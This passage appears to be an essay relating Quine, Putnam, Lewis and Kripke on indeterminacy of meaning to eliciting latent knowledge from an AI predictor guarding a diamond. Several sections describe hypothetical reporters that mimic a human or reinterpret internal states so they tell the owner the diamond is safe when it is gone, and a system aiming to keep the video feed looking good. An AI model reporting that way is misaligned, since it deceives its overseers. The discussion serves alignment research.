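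Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, uses a similar example against Quine's idea that a good manual is one that makes conversation go smoothly. He imagines a program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be extremely useful, since a secretary could delete the prefix, but every translation would be wrong. So a manual can be useful without being correct. Bostrom thinks that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that there probably isn't very much of it.

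Even if Quine is right about whole sentences, the cleaner's testimony is fairly safe. He thinks translation is reasonably determinate for observation sentences, for generalisations of the form "whenever this, that", and for words such as "and" and "not". "The pedestal is empty" is about as close to observation as a sentence can get, and theories A and B cannot differ on it because they match on everything observable.

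This is encouraging for the owner of the SmartVault, whose questions are also about things that anyone in the room could see. However, the predictor's only sensory input comes from the camera. If we define stimulus meaning by what reaches the camera, no sentence can be true of a diamond and false of a fake that looks identical on film. Davidson wanted to place the stimulus further out, at the nearest cause that speaker and interpreter share, which would make a diamond and a fake different stimuli. Quine kept it at the nerve endings. But a good enough fake would also have the same effect on the nerve endings in the cleaner's eyes. If she means diamonds and not things that look like diamonds, the difference must show up in her other dispositions, such as what she would say after a jeweller had tested the stone. If the predictor makes the same distinction, it would have to show up in the predictor's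 other calculations.

### Smith next door

Quine set his story in a jungle to make it plausible, but he says it applies in principle to English too. We can translate English into Jungle with the rabbit manual and then back into English with the parts manual, so that "There's a rabbit" becomes "There's an undetached rabbit part". The result is a perverse manual for translating English into English that fits everything English speakers say just as well as the ordinary manual does.

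George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, imagines a neighbour, Smith, who speaks English and uses it exactly as Quine does. On Quine's view, it can be correct to say that Smith's word "rabbit" refers to something other than rabbits, and Smith can correctly say the same about Quine's. So at least one of the sceptical arguments is as general as the objection needs, since it applies to neighbours and witnesses too.

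Nobody notices this because we translate our neighbours homophonically, translating each of their words by the same word of our own. Gregory points out that we depart from this only when a conversation breaks down, and then only for the word that caused the trouble. A hunter whose friend tells him to spear a couple of rabbits doesn't ask whether she means rabbits or stages in the lives of rabbits. They could regularly retranslate all of English and communicate just as well, but it would be a waste of time.

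If homophonic translation is only a convenience, then Smith's advantage over the predictor is only a convenience too. We have a ready-made translation manual for Smith's words and none for the numbers inside a network. That makes the predictor much harder to translate, but on Quine's view this difference doesn't give Smith's words a unique meaning that the predictor's states lack.

Quine's position looks inconsistent when he turns to his own words. He says there is no fact about what Smith's "rabbit" refers to, but that his own "rabbit" refers to rabbits. He can't explain the difference by claiming privileged access to his own intentions, since he thinks private intentions are irrelevant to reference.

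George argues that the position is consistent once we see what Quine means by a claim about reference. For Quine, "Smith's word refers to rabbits" means only that some adequate manual pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit". It doesn't describe a relation that holds in nature whether or not anybody discovers it, as "This man is the father of that child" does. We always do the pairing from within a language we already speak, where "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is as trivial as "'Rabbits are herbivores' is true if and only if rabbits are herbivores". Quine describes accepting such sentences as acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value. If he seriously wonders whether his word "rabbit" refers to cabbages, he must treat his old words as a foreign language and describe them in another language, whose words he takes at face value. If we then ask what he now means by "cabbage",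 he will say "Cabbages, of course!"

This clears Quine of contradicting himself, because every speaker, including Smith, can claim the exemption for their own words. But it won't satisfy someone who wants to know what makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits rather than rabbit parts. On the perverse manual, Smith's sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" means that "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts, and it comes out true, so this trivial sentence doesn't rule the manual out. Acquiescing stops us from raising the doubt about our own words, but it answers the doubt only for people who already agree with Quine that there is nothing more to reference than translation.

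George thinks Quine has a worse problem, which is explaining what assent is. Assent has to be publicly observable, so it can't be a private feeling of agreement. Quine once suggested identifying it with activity in certain muscle fibres, but people understand each other without seeing those fibres. If Quine can't explain assent, his argument is in doubt whether it is applied to Smith or to a machine.

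The predictor can't assent to anything until developers train a reporter, and what the reporter assents to depends on how they train it. Quine's method for getting started would also be risky here. The linguist asks what she would say in the native's place. A reporter that did the same, and took being in the predictor's place to mean watching the video, would be a human simulator. Quine says that the radical translator is bound to "impose about as much as he discovers". That does little harm when the linguist and the native can see the same rabbit, but the owner is asking the predictor about something he can't see.

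### Searle's rabbit

Some philosophers think that Quine's conclusion is absurd when we apply it to ourselves. Searle, in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), argued against Quine by reductio ad absurdum, which means deriving something plainly false from a set of assumptions to show that at least one of them is wrong. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that there is nothing more to meaning than dispositions to verbal behaviour.
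2. My dispositions fit "rabbit", "rabbit stage" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well.
3. So there is no fact, even for me, that I mean rabbit rather than rabbit part.
4. But I know perfectly well that I mean rabbit.
5. So there is more to meaning than dispositions to verbal behaviour.

Searle adds that if Quine were right, we couldn't even understand his thesis, because to understand it we have to recognise a difference in meaning between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". He also thinks a behaviourist isn't entitled to take English at face value when the argument gets uncomfortable, because if behaviour is all there is, the meanings of words in our own language are indeterminate too.

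Gregory replies that a Quinean can recognise the difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" forces changes elsewhere in the manual, in the translation of "same" and of plurals, whereas translating it as "rabbit" doesn't. The two English terms therefore have different roles, and we can notice this without supposing that each has a fixed reference. Gregory thinks that when Searle looks inward, he finds only his own disposition to translate English homophonically.

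This seems to answer the worry about understanding the thesis, but to be a weaker answer to step 4. A Quinean will happily say "I mean rabbit, not rabbit part", since that is a truism in English. Searle thinks the sentence also reports a fact that would rule out the perverse manual. Gregory fairly complains that Searle never says what this fact is, but people can know that something is so without being able to say what makes it so. Many readers will be surer that they mean rabbits than they are of step 1, and they can reasonably give up step 1.

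If they do, Searle's argument shows that there is a fact about what the cleaner meant, because she knows by introspection that she meant the diamond and not its parts. The court can't introspect on her behalf, so it still has to infer that fact from her words, her behaviour and the assumption that she is like other people.

The predictor gets no such help, because nobody has shown that it knows by introspection what its states are about. Searle also argues that computers don't understand anything. So someone who answers Quine in Searle's way can't rely on the comparison with the witness, and has to look for something else that gives the predictor's states their content. The reductio leaves open whether there is anything else.

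### A log of a machine's thoughts

Some philosophers want to translate an AI system's internal states on a much larger scale. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (draft, January 2025) proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's propositional attitudes moment by moment. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. Chalmers uses a broad notion of an attitude, on which even a thermostat can have a goal, because he doesn't want to wait until philosophers agree about whether machines have minds.

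The idea comes from a question David Lewis asked in 1974 about how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but developers have nearly all the corresponding facts about an AI system, so Chalmers thinks the problem is a practical one for machines.

Developers still need a theory of which attitudes go with which internal states. Chalmers says that most existing theories are based on information, use, or both. In theories based on information, a state represents whatever it varies with under the right conditions. In theories based on use, it represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at. He grants that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies" and don't give a complete account by themselves.

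One of his examples combines information and use. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a probe (a classifier that reads the network's activations) to detect whether there was a black tile on a particular square. When researchers alter the activations to represent a white tile instead, the network makes moves that suit a white tile. These results are good evidence for the log entry "There is a black tile on e4", but they are equally good evidence for "There is a stage of a black tile on e4", because nobody can replace the tile without replacing its stages. The log has the same problem as "gavagai", and so would a log of a human Othello player.

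A rival log that conflicted with Chalmers's over whole sentences would be more worrying. Suppose somebody claims that the chess program wants to lose and judges that moving its queen to f8 will make it lose. This explains the move as well as Chalmers's log does. The same wish and mistake would also explain the move if a human player made it. In both cases, we can rule this explanation out by looking at more than one move and checking what the judgements vary with. If the state labelled "I will lose" in the rival log occurs when the program is in a winning position, the label is probably wrong.

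The remaining methods that Chalmers reviews also have limits. For instance, a language model can write out its reasoning in English, which looks like a ready-made log, but its account of how it reached its answer is often inaccurate. This problem concerns the log's accuracy, so it assumes that a correct log exists.

Chalmers replies to a long list of objections, but Quine's indeterminacy isn't one of them. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises it as a problem for interpretivism, the view that a system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation assigns to it. The best interpretation is the one that makes the most rational sense of the system's behaviour and internal organisation, and several incompatible interpretations may do this equally well. If so, there may be no unique sequence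 of beliefs and desires for a thought log to recover, and the log's contents will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find constraints strict enough to allow only one interpretation.

At one point the paper says that the evidence may leave a system's attitudes radically underdetermined. That isn't enough for its conclusion, which requires the attitudes themselves to be indeterminate. The step from several equally good interpretations to no unique log depends on interpretivism, which leaves no further fact for the interpretations to be right or wrong about.

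Interpretivism and the claim that interpretations can tie apply to people as well as AI. Quine, Davidson and Lewis were writing about people, and if the argument works for an AI agent, there may be no unique log of Karl's thoughts either. According to the abstract, whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on which beliefs and desires we can correctly attribute to it. The same is true of babysitters, and parents choose them without a unique log of their thoughts.

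They can do this because the differences that matter to them usually show up somewhere. The owner of the SmartVault wants to know whether the system that runs it has the goal of keeping the diamond safe or of keeping the picture on the screen looking good. Those goals lead to different plans whenever faking the picture would be easier than saving the diamond. So even if a log that mentioned one goal and a log that mentioned the other both fitted everything the owner had seen so far, they would not fit all the facts about the system equally well.

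Rejecting interpretivism wouldn't by itself produce a unique log. A pure information theory has its own version of the rabbit problem, since a state that varies with rabbits also varies with undetached rabbit parts. Strict constraints on interpretation might produce a unique log, but they can make it less accurate. Suppose a strong chess player is tired and moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it. An interpreter who insists that she is ideally rational has to record that she wanted to lose her queen or had forgotten how pawns capture, whereas anyone who plays chess would record a blunder.

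## Putnam's rearranged reference, for a speaker and for a reporter

Quine's rival translations of "gavagai" all have something to do with rabbits, but Hilary Putnam showed that the word "cat" could refer to cherries without making any true sentence false. His argument is a short proof that uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies how the truth of sentences depends on what their words stand for. Unlike Quine's argument, it doesn't involve a linguist translating an unfamiliar language.

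### The proof

Let D be the collection of things that people talk about, and let I be an interpretation of their language. I assigns each name a thing in D, and assigns each predicate the things it applies to. "Is on" applies to pairs, so I assigns it the pair (a, b) whenever a is on b. Now let π be a rearrangement of D. It sends each thing in D to a thing in D, never sends two things to the same one, and reaches everything in D. We can use π to construct a second interpretation, I*:

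- A name that stands for d under I stands for π(d) under I*.
- If a predicate applies to certain things under I, it applies under I* to what π sends them to, and to nothing else.
- If "is on" applies to (d, e) under I, it applies to (π(d), π(e)) under I*, and to no other pairs. Longer relations work in the same way.

Every sentence then has the same truth value under I* as under I. The proof starts with simple sentences such as "Tibbles is a cat". Suppose "Tibbles" stands for d under I, and so for π(d) under I*. If "cat" applies to d under I, then it applies to π(d) under I*, so the sentence is still true. Conversely, if "cat" applies to π(d) under I*, then under I it applies to something that π sends to π(d). That thing can only be d, because π never sends two things to the same one. The same reasoning covers predicates that apply to pairs, and sentences of the form "a is the same thing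 as b".

Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep the same truth value under I and I*, because it depends only on the truth values of their parts. A phrase such as "it is a cat and it is asleep" is true of d under I exactly when it is true of π(d) under I*, by the steps above. So if d makes "Some cat is asleep" true under I, π(d) makes it true under I*. Conversely, because π reaches everything in D, anything that makes the sentence true under I* is π(d) for some d that makes it true under I. "Everything is asleep" means that nothing is not asleep, so "some" and "not" already cover "all". Repeating these steps covers every sentence that we can build from names, predicates and these words.

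Suppose D contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry, and the cat is on the mat. Let π send the cat to the cherry, the mat to the cat, and the cherry to the mat:

| Expression | Applies under I to | Applies under I* to |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is on" | (the cat, the mat) | (the cherry, the cat) |

"A cat is on a mat" is true under I because the cat is on the mat. It is true under I* because "cat" applies to the cherry, "mat" applies to the cat, and "is on" applies to the cherry and the cat in that order, even if the cherry is on the other side of the room. "A cherry is on a mat" is false under I. It is also false under I*, because "cherry" applies to the mat and "is on" does not apply to the mat and the cat in that order.

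The words can even refer to different things under the second interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* uses three sentences about sprinters: "Bolt is Jamaican", "Powell is Jamaican" and "Gatlin is not Jamaican". All three come out true if "Bolt" stands for 3, "Powell" for 5 and "Gatlin" for 4, and "is Jamaican" applies to odd numbers.

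### Cherries on trees

Someone might object that I* works only while the cat stays on the mat. If the cat jumped off, "A cat is on a mat" would become false, but under I* "is on" would still apply to the cherry and the cat, so the sentence would still be true. Perhaps we could identify the right interpretation by asking when each sentence would be true, not just whether it is true now.

Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) has an example that gets round this. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, explain how it works. Putnam leaves "is on" alone and invents two new predicates, "cat*" and "mat*", which apply to different things in different circumstances:

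| Circumstances | Cats* are | Mats* are |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks |

In the first case, "A cat* is on a mat*" is true because a cherry is on a tree. In the second it is true because a cat is on a mat. In the third it is false, provided no quark counts as being on another. So "A cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the possible situations in which "A cat is on a mat" is true. We live in the first kind of situation, where cats* are cherries. Even if we knew in which possible situations "A cat is on a mat" is true, we couldn't work out that "cat" refers to cats. Putnam also proved that such examples are possible in general.

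The linguist George Lakoff thought that any theory of meaning must rule this out, because changing the meanings of the parts of a sentence has to change the meaning of the whole. But Abbott and Hauser point out counterexamples in ordinary English. "The woman sold a car to the man" and "The man bought a car from the woman" are true in the same circumstances, although "sold" and "bought" don't mean the same thing. They are less sure that anyone could construct an example like Putnam's by changing what only one word refers to. As with Quine's manuals, the changes have to compensate for one another.

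### "Just more theory"

The obvious reply is that something connects "cat" with cats and not with cherries. People learned the word around cats, and cats cause them to use it. A causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever is linked to its use by the right causal chain, would rule out cherries as what "cat" refers to.

Putnam replied that stating a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory". The theory contains words such as "cause", which we can reinterpret along with "cat". If somebody insists that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat", the sentence is still true under a rearranged interpretation, where "causes" applies to a different relation between cherries and the rearranged counterparts of our utterances. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) compares such replies to holding up a sign that reads COW and then, when someone asks what the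 sign refers to, holding up another that reads REFERS or CAUSES. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers had previously thought that causality anchored language in reality.

Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, not trying to show that nobody refers to cats. Metaphysical realism is the view that our words correspond to a world that is independent of how we represent it, so that even an ideal theory could be false. By an ideal theory Putnam means one that is consistent, fits every observation and is as simple and plausible as anyone could wish. Because such a theory is consistent, it has models, and if the world contains enough things, we can match them with the things in one of those models so that the theory comes out true. A realist will reply that this matching is not the intended interpretation. Putnam asks what could make another interpretation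 the intended one, when this one already passes every test.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), the realist must either accept that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate or insist that an ideal theory could be false even though it has an interpretation that passes every test. Putnam thought both options were absurd. Abbott and Hauser note that Quine accepted the indeterminacy, while Putnam found it unacceptable and used it in a reductio of metaphysical realism.

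Putnam's argument, like the objection about the witness, starts from the thought that the sceptical conclusion is absurd when applied to people. Putnam located the mistake in metaphysical realism, while the objection leaves open where it lies. Someone could reject his diagnosis and still agree that "cat" does not refer to cherries.

Putnam called his alternative internal realism. On this view, we can still say that words correspond to things, as part of a scientific explanation of how speakers get around in their environment. But understanding a sentence consists in knowing what would verify it, "'Cow' refers to cows" is a tautology, and it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory is false. That last claim is hard to accept in the SmartVault case, because some thefts might leave no trace that even an ideal investigation could find.

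Putnam eventually gave up this solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes him agreeing in 2015 that a statement in our best theory might be false even if nobody could ever verify this. "'Realism and Reason' was wrong," he wrote. But he still needed another explanation of what connects "cat" with cats.

### Obeying a constraint and describing it

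Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, also begins from the absurdity of the conclusion. He compares Putnam with a man who offers a proof that there are no people, himself included. We know in advance that something has gone wrong, and we have to find out what.

Lewis blames a theory of reference that works well on a small scale. A detective can use "Jack the Ripper" to refer to whoever did certain things, because the detective's other words already refer to something. Lewis calls the large-scale version global descriptivism. It holds that every word gets its reference this way at once, from whatever interpretation makes all our beliefs true. But almost any consistent theory is true under some interpretation in almost any world with enough things in it, so on this view we could hardly ever be wrong. Lewis concludes that something else must limit what words refer to.

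Putnam would say that any further constraint on reference is just more theory. Lewis replies that this confuses obeying a constraint with making a description of it true. If causal connections constrain what "cat" can refer to, the correct interpretation has to link "cat" with things that actually stand in the right causal connection to our use of the word. An interpretation on which "cause" means something else can make the sentence "'Cat' refers to what causes us to say 'cat'" true while still breaking the constraint.

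A sceptic can ask what the word "cause" refers to in this reply, and then ask the same about every word in the next reply. Lewis admits that the sceptic can always ask another question, but he thinks this shows only that the rules of debate favour sceptics. The causal theory may still correctly describe what makes words refer, including the words used to state it.

Michael Resnik argues for the same distinction without appealing to causation, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Putnam assumes that an interpretation meets every condition we could impose if it makes all the sentences of the ideal theory true. That follows only if the theory can express every such condition. But Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. So it can't express even the condition that an interpretation makes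 all its sentences true.

According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers seem to think Lewis and Resnik are right, but Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have developed more sophisticated defences of Putnam, and whether these succeed is still an open question. Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* also defends the arguments against Timothy Bays's objections to their mathematics. The dispute is about whether anything outside a theory can determine which interpretation is correct, not about the rearrangement proof itself.

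### Scrambled dictionaries

To a logician, training a reporter looks a lot like global descriptivism. The teacher's answers are the sentences to be made true, and their words can stand for parts or states of the predictor's network. The reporter is a dictionary that links "diamond", "vault" and "inside" to these parts or states. Training adjusts the dictionary until it makes as many of the teacher's answers true as possible.

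The intended dictionary links "diamond" with the predictor's representation of diamonds. A scrambled dictionary might link it with the predictor's representation of eggs, and change enough other entries to keep the teacher's answers true. If the teacher has made mistakes, a scrambled dictionary could score better than the intended one by making the mistaken answers true as well. Such dictionaries are more likely to exist the bigger the network is compared with the set of answers.

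More training data should eliminate many scrambled dictionaries. The network's representation of eggs would have to relate to everything else in the network just as its representation of diamonds does, and few things in nature have exactly the same structure. However, a scrambled dictionary doesn't need to pass a separate test for every sentence. A consistent interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true also makes true everything that follows logically from them.

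A more extreme possibility is a Gödelizer, a reporter named after the logician Kurt Gödel. His completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and", "some" and "all") has an interpretation that makes all of them true, and logicians know procedures for constructing such interpretations. A Gödelizer works out what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the network on which that answer is true. It might not need an explicit model of the teacher if it could learn to construct suitable interpretations directly from the training answers.

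Suppose thieves have replaced the diamond with a perfect fake, and the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal. A person watching the video would say yes. The Gödelizer finds some number in the network that happens to be above zero and, for this question, lets "The diamond is on the pedestal" mean that the number is above zero. It answers "yes", which is true on that interpretation. It can make up a different interpretation for the next question. Lewis jokes about a theorist who does much the same when a critic presents a counterexample. The theorist replies that the critic has misunderstood him, because he intended his words to be taken in such a way that there were no counterexamples.

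### Whether this is Putnam's problem

Scrambled dictionaries and Putnam's rearrangements both work because it is easy to make sentences true if we can choose what their words refer to, but they raise different worries. Putnam's rearrangement preserves the truth value of every sentence at once, so if a reporter's dictionary differed from the intended one only by a uniform rearrangement of this kind, every yes-or-no answer would stay the same. A Gödelizer, however, gives the owner the wrong answer when the diamond is gone. It can do this because it matches only what the teacher would say and may change its dictionary between questions.

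To call a dictionary scrambled, we also have to suppose an intended one. The egg dictionary is wrong because it doesn't link "diamond" with the predictor's representation of diamonds. Putnam's sceptic asks what makes a state of the network a representation of diamonds, and when we pose the training problem, we assume that something does. So the training problem is one of underdetermination, which other facts about the network may resolve.

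A court could face the same problem with the cleaner. If she could decide after each question what her words had meant, nothing she said could be false and nobody would learn anything from her. A lawyer would hold her to a single meaning, and developers can try to do the same with a reporter. Penalising long computations might encourage the reporter to construct one interpretation and reuse it, perhaps for all the questions about a single plan. Making it use the same interpretation for every plan would be harder.

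Lewis's distinction has a practical counterpart here. Suppose the developers add a sentence to the training set: "'Diamond' refers to the state that diamonds cause in the predictor." A Gödelizer can make this true by choosing something convenient for "cause" to stand for, so the sentence is just more theory. But developers can also find a state in the network that changes when somebody removes a real diamond, alter that state directly, and reject any reporter whose answers about diamonds don't change with it. To pass this test, a reporter has to depend on the right part of the network, rather than just make a sentence about that part true.

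One proposal is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a network compute. The experts would answer questions about small pieces of the predictor, then about larger ones, until the reporter could take over the answering. The reporter would copy any mistakes the experts made consistently, but the training would at least favour answers based on how the network works.

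Another proposal is to follow the network through its training and record when each representation first appears. If developers know that the next batch of data will teach the predictor to recognise cats, they can watch for the part that starts recognising them. Some philosophers explain names in a similar way. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on ever since. If history helps to fix what names refer to, it could also help to fix what the predictor's states refer to.

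### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis himself preferred a constraint that doesn't depend on causal history. Most collections of things are arbitrary, such as one containing a sparrow, a shoe and some of the coffee in a cup. Others reflect real similarities, and Lewis thinks words refer more easily to these. He calls such things and collections eligible. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things are more eligible than metal things, which are more eligible than green things. Grue things (which are green up to a certain date and blue after it) are less eligible still, but far more eligible than a completely random collection.

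On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making its speakers' beliefs true and giving their words eligible referents. The interpretation on which "cat" refers to cats* makes just as many sentences true as the ordinary one. But cats* are less eligible referents than cats, because they are cherries in one situation and quarks in another, so the ordinary interpretation is better. The interpretation that replaces "is on" with an arbitrary relation in the example with three objects fails for the same reason.

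Lewis considers the objection that if the most natural properties are ones like mass, charge and the "colour" of quarks, people should have had words for these long before they had words for cats. He replies that an interpretation has to do well overall, and nothing people said before modern physics would have made much sense as talk about quarks. Cats are also still fairly natural, because we can define them in terms of the most natural properties, and that definition, though very long, would be far shorter than the definition of an arbitrary collection.

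Naturalness is less helpful with Quine's rabbits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Lewis's view as favouring rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, but Lewis says in a footnote that rabbit stages and rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. So his view excludes cherries but leaves much of Quine's indeterminacy in place. This doesn't worry him, since he thinks a sensible realist won't demand perfect determinacy.

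Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover just such classes, so anyone who takes physics at face value should accept them. This is a good defence of the claim that some properties are more natural than others, but it does less to explain why more natural properties should be easier to refer to. Lewis argues that something other than our own intentions must limit reference, and offers naturalness as his best guess. Someone could agree that reference needs such a limit but prefer a causal one.

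If Lewis is right, though, it is hard to see how naturalness could help the cleaner and not the predictor. He says that his constraint depends on the referents themselves, not on what speakers say or think or on their causal connections with the world. Diamonds are a fairly natural kind, since they are crystals of carbon. "Diamonds before noon and eggs afterwards" is an equally bad candidate for what the cleaner's word refers to and for what a state of the predictor represents. If the predictor keeps track of the world in terms closer to physics than ours, its states may even have more eligible referents than our words do.

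The other half of Lewis's balance does depend on the speaker, because we have to know what she believes before we can ask which interpretation makes her beliefs true. The cleaner expresses her beliefs in sentences, but the predictor may have nothing like sentences, only states that lead to other states and finally to a forecast. Lewis says it would be better to begin with the contents of thoughts than with language, but he expects Putnam's problem to arise again for thoughts. Someone who denies that the predictor has anything like beliefs could therefore claim that Lewis's account doesn't apply to it. They would need a theory of belief to support that claim, because naturalness doesn't support it.

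Naturalness also doesn't directly influence gradient descent. At best it helps determine which dictionary is correct, but training may still produce a human simulator.

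## Kripke's "plus" and "quus", for a person and for a calculating machine

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke describes a sceptic who starts with Kripke's own words, whereas Quine's linguist starts with somebody else's language. The sceptic also disputes Kripke's answer to a sum, while Putnam's rearrangements leave every answer as it was. Kripke found the argument in Wittgenstein's later writings, but he warns that Wittgenstein might not have approved of how he puts it.

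### 68 + 57

Suppose that Kripke has never added a number as large as 57. (If he has, a larger number will do, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) He now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. The sceptic tells him that he should have answered 5, because in the past he used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

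Every sum Kripke has ever done comes out the same whether he meant addition or quus by "plus". So if he meant quus all along, and wants to keep using the word the same way, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that "125" is correct in one sense because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and in a second sense only if "plus" stands for addition. The sceptic questions only the second. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that he meant "quus" is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about him must make it false, and he ought to be able to say what that fact is. The fact would also have to show that he was justified in answering "125" and wasn't just guessing.

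Kripke's sceptic lets the person he challenges cite any fact at all, and grants him a perfect memory and complete access to his own behaviour and states of mind. This makes the argument harder to answer than Quine's. Quine admitted only behavioural evidence, so Searle could reply that introspection shows more. Kripke's sceptic allows introspection, and claims that even this doesn't reveal a fact that settles whether the person meant "plus" or "quus".

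The sceptic asks about the past only because the sceptic and the person being questioned couldn't talk without taking the meaning of some words for granted. But if nothing made "plus" mean addition yesterday, nothing makes it mean addition today either.

Of the three sceptical arguments, this one applies most clearly to both people and machines. It begins with a person examining himself, so its conclusion can't be blamed on limited access to the mind in question. Much like developers who can read every number in a predictor, Kripke has all the facts in front of him and still has to say which of them makes one interpretation correct.

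### Past use, a rule in the head, and simplicity

Kripke's past answers don't show whether he meant "plus" or "quus", because they fit both functions. He might reply that he learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add x and y, he counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together, and counts all the marbles. The sceptic then asks what he meant by "count". Perhaps he meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of which had at least 57 marbles. In that case the answer is 5.

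Any further rule that explains "count" will also contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret. Kripke may remember saying to himself "I mean plus, not quus", but he would still have to say what he meant by that. He can't appeal to the axioms of arithmetic either, because they are made of symbols that need interpreting, and most people who can add have never heard of them.

John McDowell thinks this regress depends on a mistaken assumption, that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can guide what they do. He reads Wittgenstein as rejecting that assumption. On this view, someone who has learned to add can do so without interpreting anything first. This may well be a better description of what people do when they add. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we can still ask what makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect.

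The sceptic asks what would make it true that Kripke meant addition or that he meant quus. Addition is simpler than quus, which may be a good reason to think he probably meant addition, but it doesn't answer that question. Kripke also doesn't seem to work out what he means by comparing hypotheses about his past behaviour, as a biographer might. He worries, too, that any human standard of simplicity would itself need interpreting.

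Lewis's natural properties avoid this last worry, since they don't depend on human standards. He thinks instances of adding really are alike, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Adding is therefore easier to mean. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties such as charge and mathematical functions. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, compares Lewis's idea to cutting a diamond. A few feeble taps can split a crystal along a plane that was already there, and perhaps a few sums can pick out addition in the same way. Burgess says he can respond only with an incredulous stare. But if Lewis's idea works for people, it should also work for anything else that produces the right few sums.

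### What Kripke would have said

A more promising answer is that to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. In the same way, Kripke was disposed to answer "125" before anyone asked him for 68 + 57. This rules out quus as the sceptic first defined it, since anyone who meant that function would be disposed to answer "5".

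But the sceptic can change the definition. People die, and their brains can hold only so much, so some numbers are too long for Kripke to have any disposition to add. The sceptic can define "skaddition" to agree with addition for all the numbers Kripke could add and to give 5 for the rest. Kripke's dispositions fit skaddition exactly as well as they fit addition.

Simon Blackburn replied that dispositions cover more cases than this. We can say that a glass would break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would fall to pieces before we could get it there, so perhaps we can also say what Kripke would answer if he had enough time and memory. Boghossian objects that the glass can be just the same on Alpha Centauri as it is on Earth, whereas Kripke might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that he might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this would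 hardly show that he has that ability now. Kripke himself says that we have no idea what a person with so much extra brain would do, and that such a person might go mad.

*Kripkenstein's Monster* (Lawson, 2025) argues that philosophers have made too much of the contrast between finite minds and infinite rules. A rule doesn't have to contain every answer in advance, as long as a person can carry out a procedure that leads to the answer in each new case. This removes one source of puzzlement, but the sceptic will still ask what makes it true that the person is following that procedure and not one that changes when the numbers get long.

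A second objection to explaining meaning by dispositions is that people can be disposed to make mistakes, and the theory can't count a consistent mistake as a mistake. Suppose a woman always forgets to carry, so she answers 19 + 19 with 28. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function her answers fit, she means one on which 19 and 19 make 28, and her answer is right.

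Jared Warren tries to exclude the mistakes by counting only what people would say in normal situations, when they aren't drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. He requires that the proportion of wrong answers fall as a person does more sums in such situations. But someone who passes this test may mean addition and be answering correctly, or may mean some relative of quus and be answering incorrectly every time, with mistakes that happen to match addition. To rule out the second possibility, Warren would apparently have to add that in normal situations people who say "plus" mean addition, which is what he was trying to explain.

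Kripke also objects, more generally, that we can learn from someone's dispositions what she *will* say, but we want to know what she *should* say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves such a "should", but the other two objections don't require that it does.

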